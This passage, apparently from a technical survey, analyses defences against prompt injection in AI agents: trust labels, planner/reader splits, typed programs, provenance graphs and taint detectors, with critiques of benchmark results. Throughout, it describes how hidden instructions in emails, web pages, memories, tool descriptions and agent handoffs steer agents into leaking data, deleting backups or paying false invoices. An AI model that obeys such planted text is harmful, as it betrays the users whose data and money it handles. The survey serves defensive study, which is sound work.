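sensitive action: allow if label of the call ⊔ labels of its arguments = T

sending information: allow if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers

A developer can adjust the first rule for particular arguments. For a message, the code might require both the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but accept untrusted text in the body.

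### Three emails and a Slack message

Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes three emails and sends the summary as a Slack message. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each email Dana, who wants the summary sent to Dana's own Slack account. The program assumes that an email's sender and recipient may read it. The labels are as follows, where "all" means that anyone may read the item.

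| Step | The tool call | Its arguments | What comes back | Planner's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana makes the request | None | None | The request: T, all | T, all |
| The agent reads three emails | T, all | Number of emails: T, all | Ana's email: U, {Ana, Dana}; Ben's: U, {Ben, Dana}; Carla's: U, {Carla, Dana} | T, all |
| The second model summarizes them | T, all | Instruction: T, all; the emails: as above | The summary: U, {Dana} | T, all |
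| The agent sends the message | T, all | Recipient: T, all; message: U, {Dana} | A confirmation: U, {Dana} | T, all |

The program puts the emails, the summary and the confirmation into variables, so the planner's context stays trusted. The code allows the Slack message because the decision to send it and the recipient are both trusted, and because Dana is allowed to read the summary. A stricter rule that also required the message text to be trusted would block it.

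If Ben's email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outsider, the instruction never enters the planner's context. The second model reads it but has no tools to carry it out. That model could still write a false or empty summary, which Dana would receive. If the planner had opened the emails itself, its context would have become untrusted and the rule on decisions would have blocked the message.

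Posting the same summary in a team channel would break the rule on readers, because Ben never sent his email to Ana or Carla. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested still allows such a post if the decision to post is trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to share the information.

### How much can a yes or no carry?

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from untrusted text before it can continue. In one test task, the user asks the agent to book a named hotel for certain dates if its rating is above 4. The second model can read the reviews and answer yes or no. FIDES can restrict the model's output tokens so that it can give only those two answers, and it records the answer's type in the label. A developer can then allow the booking to depend on an untrusted yes or no, but not on untrusted free text.

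An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. With a yes-or-no answer, a fake review can determine whether the agent books the hotel, but it can't change the hotel or the dates. This limits how many different things an attacker can make the agent do, but not how much harm each one causes. For example, one wrong yes-or-no answer can make the agent pay a false invoice.

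Repeated answers add up. For *n* answers with *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₙ options:

total bits ≤ log₂ *k*₁ + log₂ *k*₂ + … + log₂ *k*ₙ

Ten yes-or-no answers can select any of 1,024 courses of action, if the agent's plan has that many. A hundred answers can spell out a 20-character email address from a 32-character alphabet, at five bits per character. An ordinary plan wouldn't assemble an address this way, but an agent that asks one yes-or-no question about each of a hundred emails still takes in up to a hundred bits.

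The labels in FIDES don't keep count. Its rule for combining types gives

(U, yes/no) ⊔ (U, yes/no) = (U, yes/no)

so the label is the same after one answer or a hundred. A developer could add a counter and require approval once the total passes some limit. Costa and colleagues left restricted answer types out of the version they tested, because most of the test tasks didn't need them, so their attack results don't show how well this protection works.

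### Writing the plan first

CaMeL also uses two models, but its planner writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him when a meeting is. Simplified, the plan is:

messages = read the "general" channel

address = ask the second model for Bob's address in messages

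send "Meeting at 3pm" to address

The planner writes this three-line program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. An interpreter then runs it. A hostile message in the channel can't add a fourth line because the planner finishes before the program runs.

The hostile message can still give a false address for Bob, and the unchanged plan would send the meeting time to the attacker. To address this, CaMeL attaches tags to every value that record where it came from and who may read it, much like the labels in FIDES. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are different from the access tokens of the same name. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call. Here it could refuse because the address came from the channel rather than from the user or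 the company's directory.

This approach suits tasks whose steps the planner can foresee. The planner can't write the steps for a request like "do whatever is on my to-do list" without reading the list. The plan can contain branches, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can affect which branch the program takes but can't create a new one. If the plan is to pay any overdue invoice, a false invoice could still trigger a payment unless a policy stops it.

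*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL in a small formal language and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee covers only how labels spread, so it doesn't help if the developer labelled a stranger's document as trusted.

Having the plan in advance also makes it possible to look for problems before running it. CaMeL's own policies check each tool call when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension turns the plan into a diagram of all the states it can pass through, and a standard verification tool checks rules such as:

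on every path: money is sent ⇒ neither recipient nor amount is tainted

If a path breaks the rule, the tool returns that path and the planner tries to repair the plan. The check treats a loop as able to run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeL's checks still run afterwards because some facts, such as who may read a particular document, are only available then.

### Judging each argument by its job

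An email's recipient field needs more protection than its text. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, build a system called PACT that reflects this difference by giving every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. A target, such as a recipient or web address, normally has to come from the user or a trusted source, while content may come from anywhere. If the user asks the agent to email a summary of a web page to their boss, the page may supply the summary but not the boss's address.

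Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor can't handle such cases if it blocks a call whenever any argument has too low a trust level. Take two calls to the same email tool:

harmless: recipient from the user, text from a web page

attack: recipient from a web page, text from a web page

Both calls contain untrusted data, so the monitor must either block the harmless call or allow the attack. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to FIDES or CaMeL, because both designs can judge arguments separately. The FIDES design includes a rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text, and CaMeL's policies inspect the tags on each argument. Fan and colleagues incorrectly describe both systems as judging only whole calls.

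More usefully, PACT also works out the roles automatically from each tool's name, argument names and description. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. Mistakes about roles mostly cause harmless calls to fail, but mistakenly labeling a web page's data as trusted could let an attack through.

An agent can make a tool call with correct arguments when it should not make the call at all. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a coding agent that reads a log of failed software tests. Anyone who can influence the log can try to influence the agent. The agent may use the log to learn which file failed, but the log should not mark a change as approved or cause the agent to write to a live database twice. Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, therefore makes three separate checks before a sensitive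 action.

The value of each sensitive argument must come from a source with authority over that argument. Trusted code can endorse a value taken from the log, but only for one purpose. For instance, once the code confirms that a file path is valid, the agent may use it as the path to edit but not as part of a command. *Causality Laundering* likewise suggests limiting each endorsement to specific values or transformations, and warns that whatever performs the endorsement must be outside the model's control.

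Another check covers what the action will do. A software patch can switch off a security test, even though it looks like content. CXI computes the exact changes the patch would make to the project and requires authorization for those changes. If the project has changed since the authorization, the check fails.

CXI also requires a single-use permission for the call itself. If the log prompted the agent to choose a tool, CXI treats that choice as untrusted, even if the tool's name comes from a trusted list. Making the call uses up the permission, so a hostile log can't trigger the call again. A hash links the results of all three checks to one exact action, and changing that action invalidates them.

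### Programs that have to pass a type check

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the rules of a programming language to control an agent. In its system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing Haskell programs. Every Haskell program has a type that describes what it returns and what effects it may have, such as writing a file. ELBA checks the type before running the program, and makes the agent try again if the program could do something the developer hasn't allowed.

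For an agent that compiles bibliographies, the developer creates a type for entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP can produce a value of this type, and the function that writes the bibliography accepts nothing else. The agent can sort and select entries freely but can't invent one. Across 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

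Zhou and colleagues handle trust labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library. As in Biba's low-water mark, reading untrusted data restricts what the program may do next. To avoid being restricted for the whole task, the program can read the data in a separate block that returns a sealed result. The outer program keeps its own label if it passes the result on without opening it. LIO checks labels while the program runs, not in advance.

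Such a block can implement Willison's two-model pattern by running a second agent that has no tools. ELBA can also let the inner agent keep its tools, because the label check stops any call that its new, lower label doesn't permit. Unlike a CaMeL agent, an ELBA agent can read a result and then write its next program in response, as long as the new program satisfies the same restrictions as the old one or tighter ones. Because what the agent does next can then depend on what it has read, the types and labels have to be right at every step.

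### Attack results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all of these approaches on AgentDojo or a benchmark derived from it. AgentDojo simulates four settings, which are an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or making a reservation, and a separate set of attacker goals. In each attack, the benchmark hides instructions for one of those goals in data that the agent will read during a user task. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

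Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, using an attack that names the tools the agent should call. They report these numbers of successful attacks on GPT-4o, after removing cases that they judged AgentDojo had counted wrongly or that were harmless:

| Agent | Successful attacks without policy checks | Successful attacks with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
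| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Every result hidden or blocked if untrusted, with no way to read it | 0 | 0 |
| Full FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The 21 successes show that hiding text doesn't protect an agent that can choose to open it. The check in code stops the remaining attacks. But Costa and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it breaks their rules. For example, they excluded a planted instruction that made the agent tell its user to visit a certain place because it was "incredibly gorgeous". FIDES isn't designed to stop that, and a user who trusts the recommendation could still lose money.

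The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the rules clearly, but a developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Transaction descriptions were labeled untrusted, but amounts were labeled trusted because no attack in the benchmark used them. The planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, and the label check allowed it. On a real account, a stranger could control the amount by sending a payment of any size they could afford.

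Fan and colleagues tested PACT with GPT-4o-mini and four Qwen models. Their results are hard to compare with those for FIDES because they count 27 attack tasks, while Costa and colleagues count 36. Without any defence, Fan and colleagues' percentages correspond to only one to three successful attacks in 27, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. Their results table shows no successful attacks with PACT, but their text gives a security rate of 96.3% for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, which would mean one successful attack for each.

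AgentDojo's standard attacks are even less informative for newer models. Zhou and colleagues ran them in the Slack setting with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, and every attack failed even with all policies off. They then built a harder test that assumes the attacker has already fooled the model. Whenever an inner agent received a planted instruction, the program deleted the agent's real task and left only the attacker's text. Without policies, 310 of 735 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7, and 114 against GPT-5.4. With policies, none succeeded against any of the four models. The harder test is better evidence for the labels than the standard one because its result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

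Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes on open models, and CXI allowed no action that lacked the required authority. In a separate test, four open models wrote 240 actions of their own, and CXI blocked all 45 unauthorized arguments and all 16 unauthorized calls among them. Like the zero for FIDES, these results show that the code enforces its rules, but they don't show whether the developer chose the right rules.

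### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

FIDES enforces its policy outside the model. In the published algorithm, the program tests every tool call against the policy and aborts if the test fails, and the model has no part in that decision. Costa and colleagues' results also show this, because successful attacks fell from 21 to none when they turned on the policy checks. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) wrongly say that FIDES relies on the model for enforcement. They use this claim to explain why FIDES would be vulnerable to their own attacks, in which an outsider tricks an assistant into revealing private information.

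The planning model selects which tools to request, when to open a variable and what queries to send to the second model. A poor choice may make the task fail or taint the planning model's own context, but the model can't skip the check.

Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES, so its performance against their attacks is unknown. In one attack, the attacker puts true and false claims about somebody in a shared document and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the remaining claims show the attacker which ones are true. FIDES could block this if the developer labelled the request as untrusted and treated a deletion from a shared document as a sensitive action. It would not block the deletion if the developer checked only outgoing messages.

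Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, also uses code to intercept every outgoing call. But if a call might reveal private data to an unknown recipient, FlowSeal asks a separate model whether the text is safe to release. FlowSeal's security proof does not cover that model's mistakes. For this decision, FlowSeal relies more on a model's judgment than the policy check in FIDES does.

### Influence on which action comes next

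Labels on arguments can miss an attack that controls which tool the agent calls. Suppose a web page persuades an agent to delete all its backups with a tool that takes no arguments. PACT would have nothing to check, and Fan and colleagues say it doesn't cover attacks in which a model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values. FIDES would block this call if the planner had read the page, because the call itself has a label. CXI would also block it, because it requires permission to make the call.

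FIDES has a related gap with secrets. An agent might read a confidential email about a merger and then open the other company's website. The request contains no text from the email, but whoever runs the site can see the visit and may guess the reason. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that passes directly into a call, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. They chose not to cover these inferences because preventing them would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything secret.

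### Labels lost between agents and sessions

A label can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarized, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treated everything in those instructions as trusted and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

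Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In their extension of AgentDojo to teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that few attacks in the benchmark exploit this weakness, which may still be important. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies on what data may go into a tool call, and a suitable policy might have stopped the email.

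The same loss can happen between sessions. Suppose an agent running FIDES saves the backup note. In the formal model of FIDES, anything a tool writes gets a label combined from the labels of everything that went into it, so the note would be untrusted. But an ordinary memory store may save only the text. Unless the developer has the program save the label and restore it when the note is read, the note may come back weeks later with the program's default label for memories, which could be "trusted".

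AgentDojo wouldn't reveal this mistake, because each test covers a single task. Das and colleagues avoided it in their email assistant by marking memories from any session that had read the inbox. CXI rejects a memory that has no label or an outdated one. That is safer than trusting it, but an agent with years of unlabelled memories couldn't use them for sensitive actions until somebody reviewed them.

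### Trusting the tool descriptions

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, since the planner needs them to decide what to do. That assumption fails when an agent gets its tools from strangers. The planner would read a hostile description in a trusted context, and every decision the description influenced would get a trusted label.

FIDES could in principle label the descriptions too. Its algorithm already includes them when it computes the label of the model's output:

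label of output = label of conversation ⊔ label of tool descriptions

But one untrusted description would then make every decision untrusted from the start, and the agent couldn't take any sensitive action. The developer could instead show the planner only reviewed descriptions. An agent that looks for new tools while it works would then have to wait for a review before using them.

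## Can authorship be traced through a model's paraphrase?

FIDES and CaMeL can follow a stranger's text as long as ordinary code moves it between variables. When a model reads the text and writes something new, the program has no record of how the model got from one to the other. Suppose the agent paraphrases a stranger's page in its backup note as "Backup procedure: share client records with the archive contact". The publisher's signature on the page covers only the page's exact words, so it fails on the note. If the agent signs the note too, both texts have valid signatures, but the signatures don't show that the note came from the page.

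Searching a model's output for phrases from its source works only if the model copied some of them. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a hidden instruction on a web page makes a research agent reword a confidential patient note as analysis and include it in its report. The report reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment but shares no exact passage with the note.

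A paraphrase can also make a claim sound more certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) planted remarks phrased as hearsay in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both rewrote every remark as a confident fact, while a store that kept the original wording never did. With the mem0 memories, agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models granted permissions that nobody had authorized in 72% of requests. Tagging the memories as unverified reduced this to 52% for Sonnet and 46% for Haiku. So even if a program recovers a lost label, the model may not act on it.

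### Influence with and without words

Wang and colleagues stress in their survey that influence includes more than copying. A hostile page can affect an agent's action in at least three ways, each leaving different evidence.

The page's content may reappear in different words, as in the backup note. A program that compares meanings rather than strings has some chance of finding it.

The page may instead change a decision without contributing any words, for example by leading the agent to delete all its backups. To detect this, a program has to determine what the agent would have done without reading the page.

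A page can also change what the agent retrieves. Suppose it claims that the company now files its backup policy under an old project's name. The agent searches its memory for that name, finds the user's outdated note containing a former contractor's address, and emails the file there. Comparing the email with the page wouldn't reveal the page's influence, because the address came from the user's note. Planted records can have a similar effect by filling up the search results, so that the user's instruction never to share the customer list doesn't reach the model. To detect this kind of influence, a program would have to repeat the search without the hostile text.

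### A graph of parents

A derivation graph records what was in the model's context when it wrote each item, so there is no need to compare texts. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives an example. On Monday, Alice tells an agent her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a note that Alice has a new code. On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The graph links Alice's message to the summary and the note, and the summary to the profile. If Alice asks the agent to forget the code, the program can follow the links to everything it has to delete. It can trace everything derived from a hostile page in the same way.

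In that example, all of Monday's messages are parents of both the summary and the note. A message about lunch is therefore a parent of the note about the door code, although it contributed nothing. *MemLineage* tries to separate real parents from bystanders by giving each link a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The developer chooses a threshold, τ, and the program ignores links at or below it. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, so a higher number is less safe:

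level of new entry = highest level among parents with weight > τ

For the backup note, with τ = 0.3, the program might record these parents:

| Parent | Level | Weight | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The company's backup schedule | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| The stranger's page | 3 | 0.5 | Yes |

The note gets level 3 no matter how the agent worded it. If the page's weight were 0.2, the program would ignore the page and the note would get level 0.

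*MemLineage* proves that taint reaches the last entry in a chain if the weight of every link from the untrusted source exceeds the threshold. The proof goes one link at a time, since a tainted parent with a strong link always raises the new entry's level. The proof doesn't show that the weights are right.

When no parent exceeds the threshold, the program treats the entry as trusted. *MemLineage* calls this the conservative choice because it doesn't assign the entry an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but it is also the most permissive choice when the agent tries to act on the entry. Louck used the same default in an imitation of the system. Developers can treat such entries as untrusted instead, but this causes more false alarms.

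Before a sensitive action, a gate finds the memory entries that the call's arguments mention and uses the lowest trust level among them. It also restricts which sources may supply each argument. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill but not from an outside to-do item. The gate can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, remove the untrusted entries and have the agent try again, or replace only the bad argument with a value from a trusted source. Because it starts from the arguments, it may miss a page that influenced only the decision to act.

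### Setting the weights

The simplest method gives every entry in the context a weight of 1. This is much like the context label in FIDES, which combines the labels of everything the planner has seen, according to *SPA* (2026). Paraphrase can't defeat this method because the program never looks at the wording. But it taints far too much, especially when an agent compresses its context. Dabirsiaghi points out that every long session requires compression, and that the summarizing model must process the whole conversation, whereas a memory manager can choose what to save. One hostile page would taint the summary and everything the agent writes from it.

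To narrow this down, the program can use a second model as a judge to score each parent's influence. The judge has to read the hostile text too, so an attacker can try to word that text to get a low score. *MemLineage* puts each text in a separate data field, instructs the judge never to treat it as instructions, and limits the judge to 20 entries of at most 2,000 bytes each. The length limit creates another gap, because a hostile sentence after the first 2,000 bytes of a page can influence the note without reaching the judge.

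The system also handles failures incorrectly. If the judge's server times out, the program assigns a low weight, which *MemLineage* describes as a safe response. But under the paper's own rule, a weight at or below the threshold removes the link, and an entry with no other strong parent becomes trusted. A timeout could therefore make the backup note trusted despite its untrusted source.

The third method uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. This requires access to the model's internals, which hosted services usually don't provide. The formula in *MemLineage* sums attention over all layers and attention heads, so as written the result can exceed 1 and would need rescaling. A passage can also receive attention without affecting what the model writes.

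*MemLineage* reports comparing all three methods, but it ran a real test only of the one that counts everything. A script with preset scores stood in for the judge, and the paper left the attention method for later work.

Weighting sources by their contribution is also a problem because a small contribution can do great harm. *LMLineage* (2026) divides credit for each output sentence among its sources. In one recorded session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge. This could help an investigator trace a destructive command to the web page it came from. But an email address might account for only a small share of a long sentence and still determine who receives the customer list.

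### Losing the trail

Agents often rewrite their notes repeatedly, and the program has to detect every link. Suppose it detects each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that taint survives five links is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

In about 23% of such chains, the last note would look trusted. After ten links, taint would survive only about 60% of the time. To keep 99% of five-link chains intact, the program would have to detect each link about 99.8% of the time. A single miss loses the taint, because later entries inherit the wrong label even if the program detects every later link.

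In practice, misses are probably not independent. An attacker who can fool the judge once may be able to fool it at every step. But if the page reaches the final note by several routes, the program may catch one route even if it misses another.

*MemLineage* studied long chains by assuming that the judge becomes less confident at each step:

weight of link *k* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*k* − 1)

| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
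|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

The rule compares each weight with the threshold separately, so taint survives all five links whenever τ is below 0.216. *MemLineage* says instead that five links require a threshold of 0.10 or less, and elsewhere that it must be below 0.10. In its tests, taint survived at exactly 0.10 and disappeared at 0.30, with nothing tested in between, so 0.10 was only the highest tested value that worked. The advice is cautious, but a developer who followed it would get more false alarms than this schedule requires.

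The schedule is a bigger weakness. The judge compares each note with its immediate parents, so there is no obvious reason for its scores to fall by 30% at every step. A real judge scoring real paraphrases might do much better or much worse.

*MemLineage* also tested three ways to break the trail, using scripted tests with one run per setting. Leaving out the untrusted parent let the attack succeed. With a threshold of 0.3, the attack also succeeded when that parent had a weight of 0.20, but the gate blocked it when the weight was 0.50. With the declining schedule and the same threshold, the gate blocked the attack after one link but not after five.

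Stricter settings stopped all three attacks. The program can refuse sensitive actions based on entries with no parents, count any positive weight from an untrusted parent, and lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocked one of four harmless tasks, sending an email based on a reminder the user had saved directly. If an entry has trusted parents on record but the program never recorded another parent, these settings can't recover the missing one.

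The record of a note's parents can be lost even without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory pipeline that merged similar notes and rebuilt their details from a fixed list of fields, silently dropping any provenance field not on the list. The developers now test automatically whether these fields survive.

One remedy, used in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), is to search earlier interactions for up to 12 more passages when a note's cited sources don't support it. Finding support there suggests that the citations were incomplete rather than that the note was wrong. But a passage can support a note without being its source. If the user and a stranger both wrote about backups, the search might find the user's message and make a note based on the stranger's page look safe.

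The record is better kept separate from the text from the start. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) did this for claims passing through five stages of agents. The claims kept their meaning better and picked up fewer unsupported details than when the agents passed on only text. It has not yet been tested whether the record survives every stage of a complete chain.

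### MemLineage with live models

In the live test with a hostile vendor document, the full *MemLineage* system stopped every attack. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and 0 of 20 with the full system. GPT-5.4 mini carried it out in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and 0 of 10 with the full system. GPT-5.2 never attempted the attack, even without a defence, so its trials did not test the system's effectiveness.

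The samples are small, so the 95% intervals for the zeros extend to 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini. If the system had no effect, all five GPT-5.3-Codex attacks would still have fallen among the undefended trials about 2% of the time. Both GPT-5.4 mini attacks would have done so about 24% of the time, so the GPT-5.4 mini result is weak evidence.

The system's main configuration gave every retrieved entry a weight of 1. The live results therefore support the gate and the stored labels, but they don't show that a program can work out which sources influenced a paraphrase.

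The six AgentDojo banking cases combined three user tasks with two attacks. The attacks succeeded in one case against the ordinary agent and in all six against the agent set up to trust tool results. The full system stopped them in every case where they had succeeded. Each case is a single session, so none tests a chain of rewritten notes.

With bad arguments replaced, the agent finished five of the six user tasks in the ordinary runs, and the more trusting agent finished four. But the correct recipients and amounts came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real banking agent would need another trusted source for them, such as invoices from the bank's own system. For a gate that only refuses calls, *MemLineage* reports four finished tasks in one place and two in another for the same ordinary runs.

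### Comparing texts after the event

Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, works mainly from the agent's logs. It builds a graph of tool calls and stores taint labels alongside memories, so the trail can continue into later sessions. For each sensitive action, it compares the tool call's arguments with every source that could have reached it. It tries four checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | What the program does | When it raises a warning | What it can miss |
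|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Adds a random code to the source text | The code appears in an argument | A rewrite that drops the code |
| Shared text | Finds the longest sequence common to both texts | The sequence is at least 15% as long as the shorter text | Complete rewording |
| Similar meaning | Compares the texts' embeddings | Similarity reaches 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory | One hostile sentence in a long page |
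| Similar passages | Splits the source and compares each piece | A piece is similar enough and covers at least 10% | Influence that leaves no content behind |

In the shared-text check, the matching parts must appear in the same order but need not be adjacent, so if the program compares letters, a long page could easily match 15% of a short email address by chance. The marker check also seems less robust than Cai and colleagues suggest. A summary that cuts off the end of a document would remove a marker placed there, yet they write that this placement helps the marker survive such summaries.

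If all four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the suspicious source with a neutral result, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a model to predict whether the agent would still make the same tool call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action. If a page told the agent to delete its backups, this test could reveal influence that no text comparison would find.

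The model only predicts what the agent would have done, and its confidence score is its own estimate. The test also replaces only one source at a time, so it might clear two pages on which an attacker has planted the same instruction, because the agent would still act if either one were replaced. Influence through retrieval is also hard to detect, because the modified history leaves everything else unchanged, including the results of later searches that the hostile page prompted.

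### How many warnings are real?

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive action in half of them. GPT-4.1 mini ran each scenario five times, and the majority of the five results decided the outcome. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms:

precision = 187 / (187 + 16) = 0.921

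recall = 187 / 200 = 0.935

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and it depends on how common real cases are. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 tasks involve untrusted influence on a sensitive action. NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 real cases. At TaintBench's false-alarm rate of 16 in 200, or 8%, it would also flag 792 of the other 9,900:

precision = 93.5 / (93.5 + 792) ≈ 10.6%

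About nine warnings in ten would then be false.

The true figure would depend on the agent's work, because most of NeuroTaint's false alarms came from one kind of case. It flagged all 14 cases in which the output covered the same topic as an untrusted source without using it, but only 2 of the other 186 negative cases. An agent that writes about the subjects it researches could produce many more of these overlaps than TaintBench contains, while an agent with varied tasks might produce fewer.

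The 8% figure may also be too low. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies covered TaintBench's negative scenarios, NeuroTaint's threshold was set using some information about the right answer.

When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the warnings from the test, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct warnings. But it had instructions to treat the benchmark's artificial markers as sensitive data and any marker reaching a tool call as unsafe. A reviewer of real warnings wouldn't have that clue.

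Rewriting also made detection harder. NeuroTaint found every case that depended on copied text, but only 35 of the 42 in which the meaning passed through several rewrites. In the scenarios run on mem0, it found 7 of 10 real cases.

NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. Part of the drop may have come from the model refusing to act, since the scenarios' labels stayed the same even when nothing hostile reached the tool. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the drop came from better behaviour by the agent and how much from more misses by NeuroTaint.

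### The comparison with FIDES

Cai and colleagues report a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540 for FIDES on TaintBench. The precision comparison is unfair because FIDES is designed to warn whenever untrusted data could have influenced an action. If an agent reads a stranger's page and then writes a report without using that page, TaintBench counts a FIDES warning as a mistake.

The low recall of the FIDES version in the test is suspicious, because a system that warns too often should at least find nearly all the real cases within a session. It gave no warnings on four frameworks, so it missed all 40 real cases there. That looks more like a problem with connecting it to those frameworks than a weakness of its rules. On the other 16 frameworks, it found 108 of 160 real cases, or 67.5%.

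It also found only 17 of 40 cases in which hostile text changed a decision without appearing in the arguments. The published FIDES design can catch such cases because it labels the call itself, but the tested version looks for known paths from sources to sensitive tools. It missed 25 of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents, which is more understandable because FIDES loses its labels if the developer doesn't store them with the agent's memory.

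On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and a selection of 79 ToolEmu cases, NeuroTaint and this version of FIDES performed almost identically. Those benchmarks measure unsafe actions rather than the path a text took, so they don't refute the TaintBench result. NeuroTaint may well be better at tracing an action to its source, but TaintBench doesn't show that NeuroTaint would protect an agent better than FIDES.

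### Answering again from fewer sources

The judge and NeuroTaint both leave the model's output unchanged and try to identify what influenced it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach. According to Cai and colleagues, the program passes on labels only from inputs it estimates influenced the output.

Such an estimate can be wrong, but the program can make its label much more reliable by discarding the original answer and having the model answer again from only the selected inputs. Suppose a user asks when the backup runs, and the context contains the company's schedule, a stranger's article and several emails. If the program finds that the schedule is enough, a fresh session receives only the question and the schedule:

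new answer = model(question, selected inputs)

label of new answer = combined label of the question and selected inputs

The model writing the new answer never sees the article, so the article can't contribute any words to it. If an error in the estimate makes the program leave out a useful document, the answer may be incomplete, but its label will still cover everything the model read, including any untrusted text.

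The article could still affect which documents the program selects. If the context contains both an old and a new backup schedule, the article might lead the first answer to rely on the old one, and the program might then keep only the old one. With ten trusted documents, there are 2¹⁰ possible selections, so the selection can convey at most ten bits per answer. An attacker couldn't use it to insert an address that none of the trusted documents contain.

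Answering again also requires another call to the model, and it helps only when the answer doesn't need the untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of the stranger's page, the program has to keep the page in the input, so the agent's note about it stays untrusted.

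## Can authority be tied to the original source, whatever the wording?

A program that estimates how much each source influenced a note will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker can word a page to make errors more likely. In June 2026, Louck proposed TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), a memory system that ignores wording when deciding what a note may cause. A trusted program, the monitor, labels each item by the channel it arrived on. Anything the agent derives from the item inherits that label, and rewriting can't raise the label's authority.

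### Labels from the channel

The monitor distinguishes four origins when it saves an item:

| Origin | What the item may do |
|---|---|
| The user | Cause sensitive actions |
| A trusted tool | Cause sensitive actions |
| The agent itself | Inform the agent's work |
| Anything from outside | Appear in answers with its source, but cause no sensitive action |

When the agent writes something new, the monitor applies one rule:

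label of new item = least trusted label among its sources

The stranger's page came from the web, so the page and the backup note are both untrusted. The monitor marks a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted.

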